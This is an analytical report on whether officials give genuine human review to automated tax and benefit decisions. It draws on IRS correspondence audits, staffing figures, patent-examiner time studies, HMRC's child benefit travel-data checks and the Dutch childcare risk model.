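In one of its case studies, recruitment software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager's training requires a review of every score, and the manager can open every applicant's answers. But the manager concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red applicants have received solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button to reject them and other applicants in the same round had a proper review.

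The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers, but it did not publish a count of the applicants affected, so its findings are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The ICO also does not count specialists' help in designing and configuring the scoring models as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular applicant. By the same reasoning, a tax authority could not defend its decisions by pointing to the staff who designed its system. The IRS staff who write ACE's rules and letters, for example, are not taking part in each audit.

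The ICO applies the legal test to the decision about each applicant, so a tax authority cannot rely on an average across its system. If officials examine 80% of cases carefully, taxpayers in the other 20% may still have received solely automated decisions.

Unlike recruitment, where the applicants who get little human attention are the ones rejected, tax risk selection usually leads to a return being accepted as filed if the software passes it over. This is partly why the Dutch regulator saw no significant effect in being passed over. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, automation alone handled most returns without difficulty in the 2026 US filing season. But if a taxpayer has forgotten to claim a deduction, nobody may notice. And when an authority promises that an official reviews every case, it may mean only the cases that its software selected.

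### A completed trace

Denise, a fictional bus driver in Ohio, claims the EITC for a nephew who lives with her. She does not realise that the first two letters are about an audit. Her reply, with school and medical records, reaches the IRS on day 100, after the file for the statutory notice has gone to the print centre. An examiner reads it on day 108 and allows the credit. No automatic check sends her case to staff before then.

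| Outcome | Trigger | Who can stop it | If nobody acts | Has a person considered the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the IRS holds the refund and asks for proof | Automated rules select the return | An examiner, once Denise replies in writing | The refund stays on hold and the next letter follows | No |
| Day 42: a report proposes removing the credit | The waiting period ends without a reply | Staff, if a reply arrives before the letter goes out | The case moves towards a statutory notice | No |
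| Day 105: the statutory notice starts the 90-day court deadline | The next waiting period ends without a reply | Staff, but only until the file goes to the print centre | The notice goes out while Denise's reply waits | No |
| Day 108: the examiner allows the credit | Denise's written reply | The examiner, who could refuse the credit | ACE closes the case around day 211 and Denise loses the credit | Yes |

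A count of cases an examiner handled would include Denise's, even though the IRS held her refund for more than three months before anyone considered her claim. If she had never replied, the last column could have read "no" at every step from the first letter to the loss of the credit.

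## Measuring workload and time per case

A trace can show that an official handled a case before it affected the taxpayer, but not whether the official had enough time to consider the facts. An assessor can start to check this with simple arithmetic.

### The capacity test

Officials can review every case properly only if they have enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the time the reviewers have.

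Suppose ten officials each have six hours a day to check proposed tax bills. The software sends them 300 bills a day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking every bill properly would take 100 hours a day, but the officials have only 60. They can check 180 bills properly and approve the other 120 unread, spend 12 minutes on each of the 300, or let a backlog build up.

Naito expects reviewers to miss more errors if they hurry or skip cases. The authority may not notice, because it learns of errors mostly when its reviewers catch them. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it doesn't predict how quickly reviews get worse once the work exceeds the time available.

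Failing the test is strong evidence that some cases did not get a proper review, although it doesn't identify which ones. Passing is much weaker evidence that every case was properly reviewed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Extra time mainly helps with knowledge.

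Naito is mainly concerned with fields where anyone can submit material, such as patent applications and court filings, because generative AI could make the work grow faster than an institution can hire. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds only 2.6 years before it exceeds their capacity. Refund claims and appeals could grow in this way. Audits are different because the tax authority decides how many to open.

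### The IRS figures for 2021

In fiscal 2021, the IRS opened 515,612 correspondence audits and had about 1,143 tax examiners to work on them, or about 451 audits per examiner. These figures come from the IRS's reply to recommendations from the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The advocate's comment gives 1,433 examiners, or about 360 audits each. One of the two examiner counts is probably a typing error.

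To turn 451 audits into time per case, suppose that an examiner has 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings. That figure is only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on what the assessor counts.

| What the calculation includes | Audits per examiner | Hours per audit |
|---|---|---|
| All audits, 1,143 examiners | 451 | 3.3 |
| Only audits with a reply | 237 | 6.3 |
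| The same, less 5% of examiners' time for telephone calls | 237 | 6.0 |
| The same, with 1,433 examiners | 189 | 7.6 |

The biggest change comes from leaving out the 47% of audits that went unanswered or undelivered, since they take little or no examiner time. Telephone calls make less difference because the two IRS divisions that run these audits used 4% and 5% of their audit resources to answer calls in fiscal 2019.

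Even six hours overstates the time an examiner spends on the evidence, because the examiner also has to research the account, write letters and record reasons, and a taxpayer may send documents several times. Some of the hours go to audits from the previous year. The average also doesn't distinguish a case that takes 20 minutes from one that takes two days.

The figures do show how much the IRS depends on taxpayers not replying. It bases the number of audits on its staffing, but opens far more than its staff could examine if everyone replied. If a proper review takes five hours, the audits with a reply would need about 1.35 million hours, and 1,143 examiners would have about 1.63 million hours after telephone work. If every taxpayer replied, the reviews would need 2.58 million hours and the IRS would fail the capacity test. A campaign that persuaded more people to answer their letters could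 therefore make each review worse, unless the IRS also hired examiners or opened fewer audits.

### IRS staffing and technology since 2025

The IRS has lost many employees since then. According to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's official watchdog, 31,273 employees left between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. They included about 32% of tax examiners, or 5,001 people according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the IRS filled 49 tax examiner posts, compared with 2,238 for staff who answer the phones. The title "tax examiner" also covers people who process returns, so these numbers don't show how many correspondence auditors remain.

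When staff numbers fall, audits per employee can stay level if the agency also starts fewer audits. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the number of IRS examination and collection employees fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 19,612 a year later. TIGTA linked the cuts to a 30% fall in new audits of individuals. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Staff and new audits fell by similar proportions, so new audits per employee may have barely changed that year. By January 10, 2026, however, staff numbers had dropped again, to 17,517.

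The IRS has less control over other kinds of work. In *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season*, a memo from TIGTA to the IRS commissioner, Tengesdal (2026) warned that staffing was back to its October 2021 level while backlogs of letters and amended returns had grown significantly. During the 2026 filing season, the IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns during processing, including 2.6 million for suspected identity theft and 896,000 for other suspected fraud. Most suspensions did not cause long delays, but about 1.1 million taxpayers waited longer than normal for a refund, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026).

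A staff list does not reliably show how much time is available for this work. In February 2026, the IRS moved 1,173 employees from other units to taxpayer services for 120 days, and later extended most of the moves. They kept their old positions on paper, so an assessor counting posts would have placed them in units where they were not working. Phone duty can also take up more time than the calls themselves. In the 2023 filing season, staff who handled both calls and taxpayers' accounts spent up to 34% of their phone time waiting for calls, nearly 1.3 million hours in all. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calculated that they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time at their normal rate.

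Overtime has the opposite effect because it adds hours that a count of employees leaves out. Federal News Network's *Amid staffing cuts, IRS sees overtime hours spike* also reports TIGTA's warning that too much overtime can lower the quality of work.

The AI agents that the IRS began to adopt in 2025 could shorten the time each case takes by searching and summarising files. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) and the National Taxpayer Advocate have not yet published a measurement of any time saved in audits. In October 2025, TIGTA (2025) planned to examine how the IRS was using new technology in its examination and collection work. In January 2026, the National Taxpayer Advocate reported widespread complaints about unhelpful AI tools, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Before concluding that an AI tool saves time, an assessor should ask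 how long reviews take with and without it, and should count the time officials spend checking its summary against the file.

### Finding out how much time a case needs

The hardest part of the capacity test is working out how much time a proper review needs. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in its draft guidance that the ideal amount of time depends on the context, but that human involvement is less meaningful the less time a reviewer has. It suggested asking how long reviewers usually have, how that compares with the nature of the decision, how many cases they assess on an average day, and whether they must complete a minimum number.

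Officials may currently spend less time on each review than they should. If they are already hurrying, using their average time as the standard can make an excessive workload look reasonable.

A better approach is to take a random sample of cases and time experienced officials as they carry out the steps that the authority's own manual requires, without a daily target. Timing their ordinary work could leave out some of those steps. The IRS manual, for example, told examiners to consider other years' returns with the same issue, where appropriate. But the 15 tax examiners interviewed for TIGTA's *Improvements to the Correspondence Examination Process May Increase Taxpayer Compliance* (2021) generally said that they looked mainly at the year the IRS had given them.

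The timing should also include the work an official does after reaching a conclusion. Naito separates a reviewer's work into identifying what kind of statement they are looking at, judging it, and responding to it. In a tax case, responding might involve writing to the taxpayer, recording reasons and correcting the figure in the system. This often takes longer when the official disagrees with the software. If the time allowance covers only clicking "approve", officials will fall behind whenever they reject a proposal.

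The assessor should look at the spread of times as well as the average. Suppose 80% of cases need 5 minutes and 20% need an hour. The average is 16 minutes, which is enough if officials can spend more time on the hard cases and less on the easy ones. If the system limits every case to 16 minutes, the hard ones will get about a quarter of the time they need.

### What time logs and queues reveal

Casework software can record when an official opens a file, which documents they view and when they approve the result. These logs are most useful for identifying work that was not done. If nobody opened the taxpayer's letter before the approval, the official probably didn't consider it, unless they had seen it elsewhere.

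The length of time recorded in a log is less reliable. An official may leave a file open over lunch, or may have read a printed copy before opening the file on screen. The assessor should therefore add up all the time spent on a case before the decision, across every system the staff use. Some entries do not measure anyone's work, such as the six minutes that the IRS's ACE software adds by default when it closes an audit. If an official approves cases in bulk, the log may contain a single time for the whole batch.

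A daily total can settle some disputes about individual logs. An official who approves 200 cases in a seven-hour day spends at most 2.1 minutes on each that day, on average. The authority would then have to show that the official, or a colleague, had done the real work earlier.

Queue length is also hard to interpret on its own. A growing queue means that cases arrive faster than officials finish them, which may be because officials have refused to shorten their reviews. A short queue might mean that officials have plenty of time, that they are rushing, or that the software releases cases when a deadline passes. Comparing the queue with the number of incoming cases and staff hours helps to distinguish these explanations. If incoming cases rise by half while staff hours and the queue stay the same, the average time per case must have fallen by about a third. The assessor can then ask which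 part of the review has become shorter.

A surge of approvals just before a deadline is similarly hard to interpret. US patent examiners submit much of their work at the end of the periods over which their employer measures output. The US Commerce Department suspected procrastination, but Frakes and Wasserman (2020) point out in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* that a surge alone does not prove it. An examiner might work steadily for two weeks and submit everything on the last day. To tell steady work from a last-minute rush, the assessor needs to know when officials opened the documents and wrote their reasons, as well as when they submitted their decisions.

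### How less time changed patent examiners' decisions

Research on patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough for a patent, also provides strong evidence that time pressure can change official decisions. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications that the US patent office had finished processing by July 2012.

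The office sets the expected hours per application according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion reduces the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. At GS-7, one of the lower grades, an examiner had 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence and 19.7 hours for one about compound tools. At GS-14, the allowances were 23.4 and 10.2 hours.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones could mislead, because the people who stay and win promotion might always have been more willing to grant patents. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within each technical group, so promoted examiners were unlikely to receive better ones.

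As patent examiners' time per application roughly halved between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The extra patents seemed weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

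Promotion changes more than the time allowance, so something else could explain the rise in grant rates. The top promotions also let examiners sign off work without a colleague's review, but grant rates also rose after lower promotions that reduced the time without giving this freedom. Grant rates jumped on promotion and then tended to fall the longer examiners stayed in a grade, so the rise wasn't just a matter of examiners becoming more lenient with age. Frakes and Wasserman suggest the fall within a grade may be because examiners gradually learn to work within the shorter time.

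The study does not prove that any particular patent was invalid. It assumes that examiners who have enough time usually reach the right decision. If GS-7 examiners were too strict, some of the extra patents may have been correctly granted.

The general lesson, that time pressure favours the decision that takes less work, applies to tax better than the numbers do. A patent examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application must grant it, so time pressure favours the applicant. A tax official may be able to accept the software's figure with one click but have to write reasons for rejecting it, so time pressure would favour the software's figure. In a correspondence audit, where the taxpayer has to prove a claim, a hurried examiner might reject documents they would accept after a closer reading.

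These effects are plausible, but the patent study did not test them. Its examiners spent hours searching technical literature and were not given a software recommendation. An assessor therefore cannot use the 19-point rise in patent grants to estimate how many more wrong tax bills officials would approve. Still, a time allowance that sounds generous may not be sufficient, since even patent examiners with ten hours or more appear to have cut their work short.

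### When a quick review is enough

A short review may still be a good one. If a proposed bill taxes interest from a foreign account and a letter from the bank shows that the account belongs to someone else, an official may need only a minute to see the mistake. TIGTA explains that correspondence audits are generally narrower and less complex than in-person audits. An official who has seen hundreds of similar documents will also be faster than a beginner.

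Brief reviews that miss errors are harder to justify for tax than for patents. An invalid patent that nobody uses may do little harm, but a wrong tax bill costs the taxpayer money even if they never appeal. In 2001, the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that because so few patents lead to lawsuits or licences, it is better for courts to examine those few in detail than to give examiners more time for every application. Frakes and Wasserman have since used their data to study whether extra examination time would be worth its cost.

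The objection about simple questions is stronger, but the authority should be able to support it by identifying the question the official had to answer and the document that answered it, and by showing that the official had seen that document. It should also allow for cases that only look simple. For example, whether a child lived with a taxpayer is a yes-or-no question, but school records, medical letters and another relative's claim may conflict.

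Review times can help show whether officials are sorting simple cases from difficult ones, if the assessor compares the times with the contents of the files. Officials who are doing this should usually spend longer on files with conflicting documents. If long and short files all take about the same time, the assessor should ask the official why.

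## Examining targets, staffing and blame

An official who has time to examine a case may still have good reasons not to. Suppose a tax office's manual requires officials to review every case in full, and the office expects each of them to close 20 cases a day. Rejecting the system's proposal takes longer than approving it, so an official who rejects five may miss the target and have to defend five decisions, while a colleague who approves all 20 finishes on time.

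Staffing and blame can also lead officials to approve wrong proposals. A new or temporary employee may not recognise an error, or may not feel secure enough to challenge it. An official who rejects a correct proposal can be blamed for the lost tax, whereas one who approves a wrong proposal can say they followed the software, and the taxpayer may never complain.

This can happen without any manager intending it, because different parts of an organisation set its budgets, targets and staffing, and each choice can look reasonable to the people making it. Pressure to recover money played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and a savings forecast was part of the context when HMRC stopped the child benefit of thousands of eligible families in 2025.

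### HMRC's pilot with travel data

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with them between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can go on for years paying someone who has moved abroad. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to find these people in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

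In a pilot that began in March 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that a match needed further checking. The data showed who had intended to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left; someone who flew out and came home by ferry could also appear never to have returned.

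Experienced compliance staff therefore first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages, because a claimant who still had a UK job probably still lived in the UK. The check required judgement, since a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer, and it could not help self-employed people. The check removed 12% of the matches, and HMRC kept paying those families without contacting them.

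HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claimants, stopped their payments immediately and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible. It used these results to forecast that the full programme, together with some smaller compliance work, would save about £14 for every £1 it cost. The government usually expects work of this kind to save at least £3 for every £1.

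### How the employment check moved to the end

HMRC planned to staff the first full rollout with its tax credits staff, who had compliance experience. When they were not available in time, it used temporary staff. It considered the PAYE check too complicated for them to do at the start, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped.

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check. They also approved a 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC told the auditors that staff had felt empowered to make these decisions. The programme had no senior responsible owner (the official accountable for the whole project), and nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the check.

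The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months it had used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC contacted one mother about 18 months after she took a five-day trip to New York, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

The first public explanations did not mention the staffing problem. In HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the government said that HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process". The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, also spoke of streamlining to MPs. HMRC later told the auditors that staffing had been a key reason. Both accounts can be true, but anyone who heard only the first would not have known to ask about staffing.

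### What HMRC counted

HMRC's performance measures included the number of claimants the Home Office had identified, the number of suspected frauds, the losses prevented and the share of opened cases that turned out to be fraudulent. HMRC had no direct measure or target for how claimants experienced the process.

Poor matches would eventually lower the share of fraudulent cases, but that share was hard to interpret in the first months. Eligible people could clear their names as soon as they replied, whereas HMRC had to wait for a deadline to pass before closing the case of anyone who did not reply. A low share in October might therefore have meant that the matches were bad or only that the slower cases were still open.

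HMRC opened 268 enquiries in the week beginning September 8, 2025, and 5,240 in the week beginning October 20. That was its busiest week for opening cases, and it came after HMRC had realised, around the middle of October, that it needed to act because calls from claimants were rising. The government had paid for 180 extra counter-fraud staff to support the expansion. If all of them had been working on these cases, each would have had about 120 open enquiries that week.

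HMRC tracked calls, which gave it the clearest early signal of a problem. Total complaints about child benefit did not rise. A parent who has just lost a payment is likely to call the number on the letter before making a formal complaint, so an authority that tracks only complaints may learn of a problem late.

### The results of the first rollout

By October 2025, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped the payments in all of them. The National Audit Office used HMRC data from April 2026 to compare the outcomes with the pilot's.

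| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The PAYE check's share of the pilot is 13% here but 12% earlier because the table leaves out 79 matches that HMRC removed for other reasons, such as the claimant's death.

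HMRC attributes the fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38% mainly to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents. That probably made it easier for some ineligible claimants to pass. The longer search period may also have produced more false matches, for example by flagging trips that parents took before their child was born. Moving the check cannot by itself explain the fall, because the comparison includes people whom the check cleared at either stage.

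The move did change when the check helped people. In the pilot, the 527 people it cleared never lost a payment, whereas in the rollout 5,327 people lost their payments before HMRC looked at the employment records that would clear them.

The errors were also spread very unevenly. Marks (2026) told the Treasury Committee in a letter that 744 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, where no routine check records their return. An HMRC director told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for anyone to spot the pattern.

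HMRC also ended the payments of people who did not reply, so "confirmed ineligible" does not always mean that an official had evidence of a move abroad. HMRC hasn't broken the 38% down into those who admitted leaving, those whose documents failed to satisfy an official and those who did not reply. Some of the people who did not reply had surely emigrated, but others may have missed a letter, as happens in the IRS's postal audits.

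### Why HMRC first reported 71%

In January 2026, Marks told MPs that by the end of December HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (71%) as eligible. It had confirmed 1,109 (just under 5%) as ineligible. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reported the 71% as people whose payments had resumed. The National Audit Office, however, later put the shares at 59% eligible and 38% ineligible.

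Part of the difference was a recording error. HMRC had counted some cases that it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's March letter to MPs. The corrected number of eligible claimants at the end of December was about 12,800, or 54%.

The other part was timing, because about 10,000 enquiries were still open at the end of December and most were later decided against the claimant. Over the next two months, the number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 to 9,600. Marks had warned MPs in January that the ineligible share would probably settle between 30% and 50%, so the 5% was never a forecast, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

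By July 27, 2026, after some people had successfully asked HMRC to reconsider, the count stood at about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

### HMRC's defence

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making at any stage. Staff had to suspend payments manually, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a claimant's request for more time. They also interpreted claimants' evidence before making a final decision.

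The defence is stronger for the final decisions than for the suspensions. Claimants learned of the enquiry from the letter saying their payments had stopped, so nobody could have asked for more time beforehand. Unless staff looked further before suspending payments, they could consider only the travel match and the results of a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad. The National Audit Office did not review individual claims, so its report doesn't establish what each member of staff looked at. What they looked at mattered legally, because the UK's old Article 22 was still in force in 2025.

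HMRC also argued that its approach was less of a burden than regularly asking every family to confirm its eligibility. It correctly expected to affect less than 1% of claimants. But those families had to manage without the money while they collected bank statements, travel records and letters from schools and doctors, which is more than the "small additional administrational burden" HMRC had predicted.

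Early in the controversy, HMRC was confident that it had suspended most of the payments correctly, according to Revenuebenefits, a website for benefits advisers. Most of the enquiries were still open, so HMRC could not have known this, and most of the claimants turned out to be eligible.

Once HMRC recognised the problem, it acted within two to four weeks. It stopped opening cases, trained the new staff to carry out a simpler PAYE check, restored 5,327 payments automatically and apologised. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cites the small sum as evidence that the harm was limited. However, people had to show a financial loss or distress to receive anything, so the figure probably leaves out many who were harmed but did not seek compensation.

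### The savings

HMRC's best argument is that the programme found thousands of people who were receiving money they weren't entitled to. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had first expected for the year. That estimate didn't yet include the cost of putting things right. In September 2026, Marks expected the five-year savings to fall short of the £350 million the government had announced.

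The forecast return of 14 to 1 compares the fraud and error prevented with what the government spends on preventing it. It excludes the hours that eligible parents spend proving where they live. A manager could therefore improve the ratio by replacing an experienced official's check with a letter, even if families spent more time responding to the letter than HMRC had spent on the check.

A shortfall in savings can also create pressure to widen the search. HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer period for identifying people who may have left the UK, to make up part of the shortfall. An unplanned extension of that period to five years caused some of the errors in the first rollout. Marks promises safeguards, including a check that the absence did not come before the child benefit award.

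### The second rollout

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 and again checks PAYE records first. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC has also shortened the forms, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

HMRC first capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked how staff handled every case, and HMRC planned to bring in experienced compliance officers before expanding further. The cap let HMRC find mistakes while they affected dozens of families instead of thousands.

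By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have raised the rate considerably. Almost half of the roughly 650 closed cases involved ineligible claimants. That compares well with the first rollout, but five out of six enquiries were still open. HMRC's letter does not include the separate team's findings, which would be better evidence of how carefully staff reviewed the cases.

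Finding enough experienced staff may remain difficult. HMRC recruited more than 1,600 compliance staff in 2025-26 and has to find £886 million of efficiencies by 2028-29, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). That is about 15% of its planned spending, the largest share of any department.

### When an official gains by overriding

Incentives also affect individual officials, as a simple hypothetical calculation can show. Suppose an official thinks the software's proposal has probability p of being wrong. Overriding it takes extra time, which the official counts as a loss of t. The official earns credit g if the override is correct and receives blame B if it is wrong. Accepting the proposal brings neither credit nor blame.

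The official's expected gain from overriding is:

p × g − (1 − p) × B − t

This is positive only if:

p > (B + t) / (g + B)

With B = 4, t = 0.5 and g = 1, the threshold is 4.5 / 5, or 90%. If wrongly accepting a proposal does as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the official should override any proposal that is more likely to be wrong than right. But an official who responds only to these incentives will approve a proposal that they believe is 80% likely to be wrong.

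An authority can lower the threshold in several ways:

| Change to the example | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Halve the time cost, to 0.25 | 85% |
| Double the credit for a correct override, to 2 | 75% |
| Cut the blame for a wrong override, to 1 | 75% |
| Add blame of 4 for accepting a wrong proposal | 50% |

The last change adds the new blame to the bottom of the fraction, giving 4.5 / 9. It works well in the example because the official now faces the same blame for either kind of mistake. If nobody is blamed for accepting errors and the burden of the time spent is at least as large as the credit, the official never gains by overriding, even when certain that the software is wrong.

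In HMRC's pilot, 46% of the matches investigated belonged to people whom HMRC later confirmed as eligible or cleared through their employment records. An official who knew only that figure about a claimant would be far below a 90% threshold for continuing the payment, and so would stop it. Evidence of a current UK job could make the same official confident enough to continue it. When HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end, the people deciding whether to suspend payments no longer had that evidence.

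Nobody has measured B, t or g for HMRC's staff, and many officials will correct a mistake out of duty, even if it counts against them. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask than for predicting what officials will do. An assessor can find out who hears about a wrong override, who hears about a wrong approval, and what happens to the official in each case.

### The US ban on enforcement targets

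US law removes one of these incentives. After Senate hearings in 1997 about heavy-handed tax collection, Congress passed the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998. Section 1204 forbids the IRS from using records of enforcement results, such as the amount of extra tax an employee has assessed or the number of properties seized, to evaluate employees or to set production quotas or goals for them. Evaluations must also cover how fairly employees treat taxpayers, and supervisors must certify every quarter whether they have followed the rules.

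TIGTA checks compliance each year, largely by sampling appraisals and other management records. Its reviews have generally found a few breaches and no widespread use of the banned figures. This is fairly good evidence that the law has kept enforcement totals out of written appraisals. It is weaker evidence of what managers tell their staff in conversation, or of whether examiners are more willing to decide in a taxpayer's favour.

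The IRS seized property about 10,000 times in fiscal 1997, before the Act, and only 161 times in fiscal 1999, after it. However, as well as banning targets, the Act added new procedures for seizures and required the IRS to dismiss employees for certain kinds of misconduct, including some violations of taxpayers' rights. Employees therefore had less to gain from taking action and more to fear. The drop in seizures doesn't show how much the ban on targets contributed, or how many of the seizures that no longer took place would have been justified.

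The ban also allows measures that don't reveal the result of a case, such as the number of cases an office closes. These avoid rewarding staff for raising more tax, but they can still discourage careful review, because approving a decision without reading it counts the same as rejecting one after thorough research. An assessor should therefore ask about speed and volume even when an authority has no revenue targets.

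### Documents to request

An authority's policy on human review will rarely mention pressures like these. The following records are more likely to reveal them:

- **The business case and savings forecast.** These show how many wrong claims or returns the authority promised to find. HMRC's forecast assumed 20,475 ineligible child benefit claims in the first year.
- **Performance reports and team targets.** The assessor should check whether any figure gets worse when the authority takes money from someone who does not owe it.
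- **Appraisal criteria, with a sample of anonymised appraisals.** For temporary staff, the assessor also needs the terms on which managers extend their contracts.
- **Planned and actual staffing.** This should cover grade, experience and training dates, because HMRC's plan named experienced staff who were not there when the work began.
- **Every version of the process, with notes of who approved each change.** A comparison between the pilot and the rollout would have revealed that the PAYE check had moved.
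- **Instructions for rejecting a proposal.** The assessor should count the extra steps, reasons and approvals that a rejection requires.
- **Quality reports and records of disciplinary action.** These can show whether managers follow up wrong approvals as often as wrong overrides.
- **Calls, complaints and appeals, broken down by group and by week.** National totals can hide a problem as concentrated as the one in Northern Ireland.
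- **Risk and data protection assessments, and evidence that someone acted on them.**

HMRC's data protection assessment shows why the last item includes more than the assessment itself. According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, which draws on documents released under freedom of information law, HMRC rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", and relied on appeals to correct mistakes. In the assessment, HMRC also promised weekly meetings that would quickly identify problems and could halt the programme. In *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister confirmed that compliance teams could share feedback every week, but said that HMRC does not routinely publish it. The minutes of the weekly meetings would show whether anyone raised the wrongful suspensions, when, and who decided to carry on.

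The auditors also interviewed HMRC officials and watched compliance teams process cases. An assessor with similar access should speak to the temporary staff as well as the managers who designed the work, and ask them to describe the last time they rejected what the software proposed.

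## Checking what the official can see, understand and change

Even an official with plenty of time and nothing to lose by disagreeing with the software can consider only the evidence they can find and make only the changes that the rules and the system allow. Both limits mattered in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The algorithm that people often blame did discriminate, but harsh rules and manual fraud investigations also did a great deal of the damage.

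### How the Dutch risk model chose applications

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for some on low incomes. Parents get the money in advance, and the tax administration works out the exact amount after the year ends. Paying in advance helps families but is open to abuse. In one well-known fraud, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

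From 2011, the administration's benefits office focused more and more on fraud, partly because of political choices. In 2013 it began using a risk model. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in detail in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

Software calculated each award and drafted a decision. Once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions without anyone looking at them, except for a small number that the office held back for checking. The risk model helped choose these. The office had trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The model compared new applications with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare, and gave each a score from 0 to 1. A higher score meant a closer resemblance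 to the incorrect applications.

Officials then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office also gave another version of the rule, in which officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores. Under either version, an application that was probably correct could reach an official because it scored higher than others that month.

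The office's director said the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not have to repay large sums later. This was sensible, and achieving it depended on officials being able to tell a mistake from an unusual but correct application.

### What the reviewing official knew about a high score

The official could see the information the parent had entered, and could phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to the office. After that, the official could approve or adjust the award. But the official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax administration confirmed to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

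Suppose a father's application was given a high risk score mainly because the nursery was 70 kilometres from his home. An official who knew this could have asked him about the distance, and he could have explained in a minute that he worked next door to the nursery. Without knowing this, the official had to search the whole application for an unspecified problem and might have asked for every contract, invoice and bank statement. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the risk model, describes parents who asked what was wrong with their applications and got no answer. If the model had selected their case, the official could not have told them which indicators were responsible.

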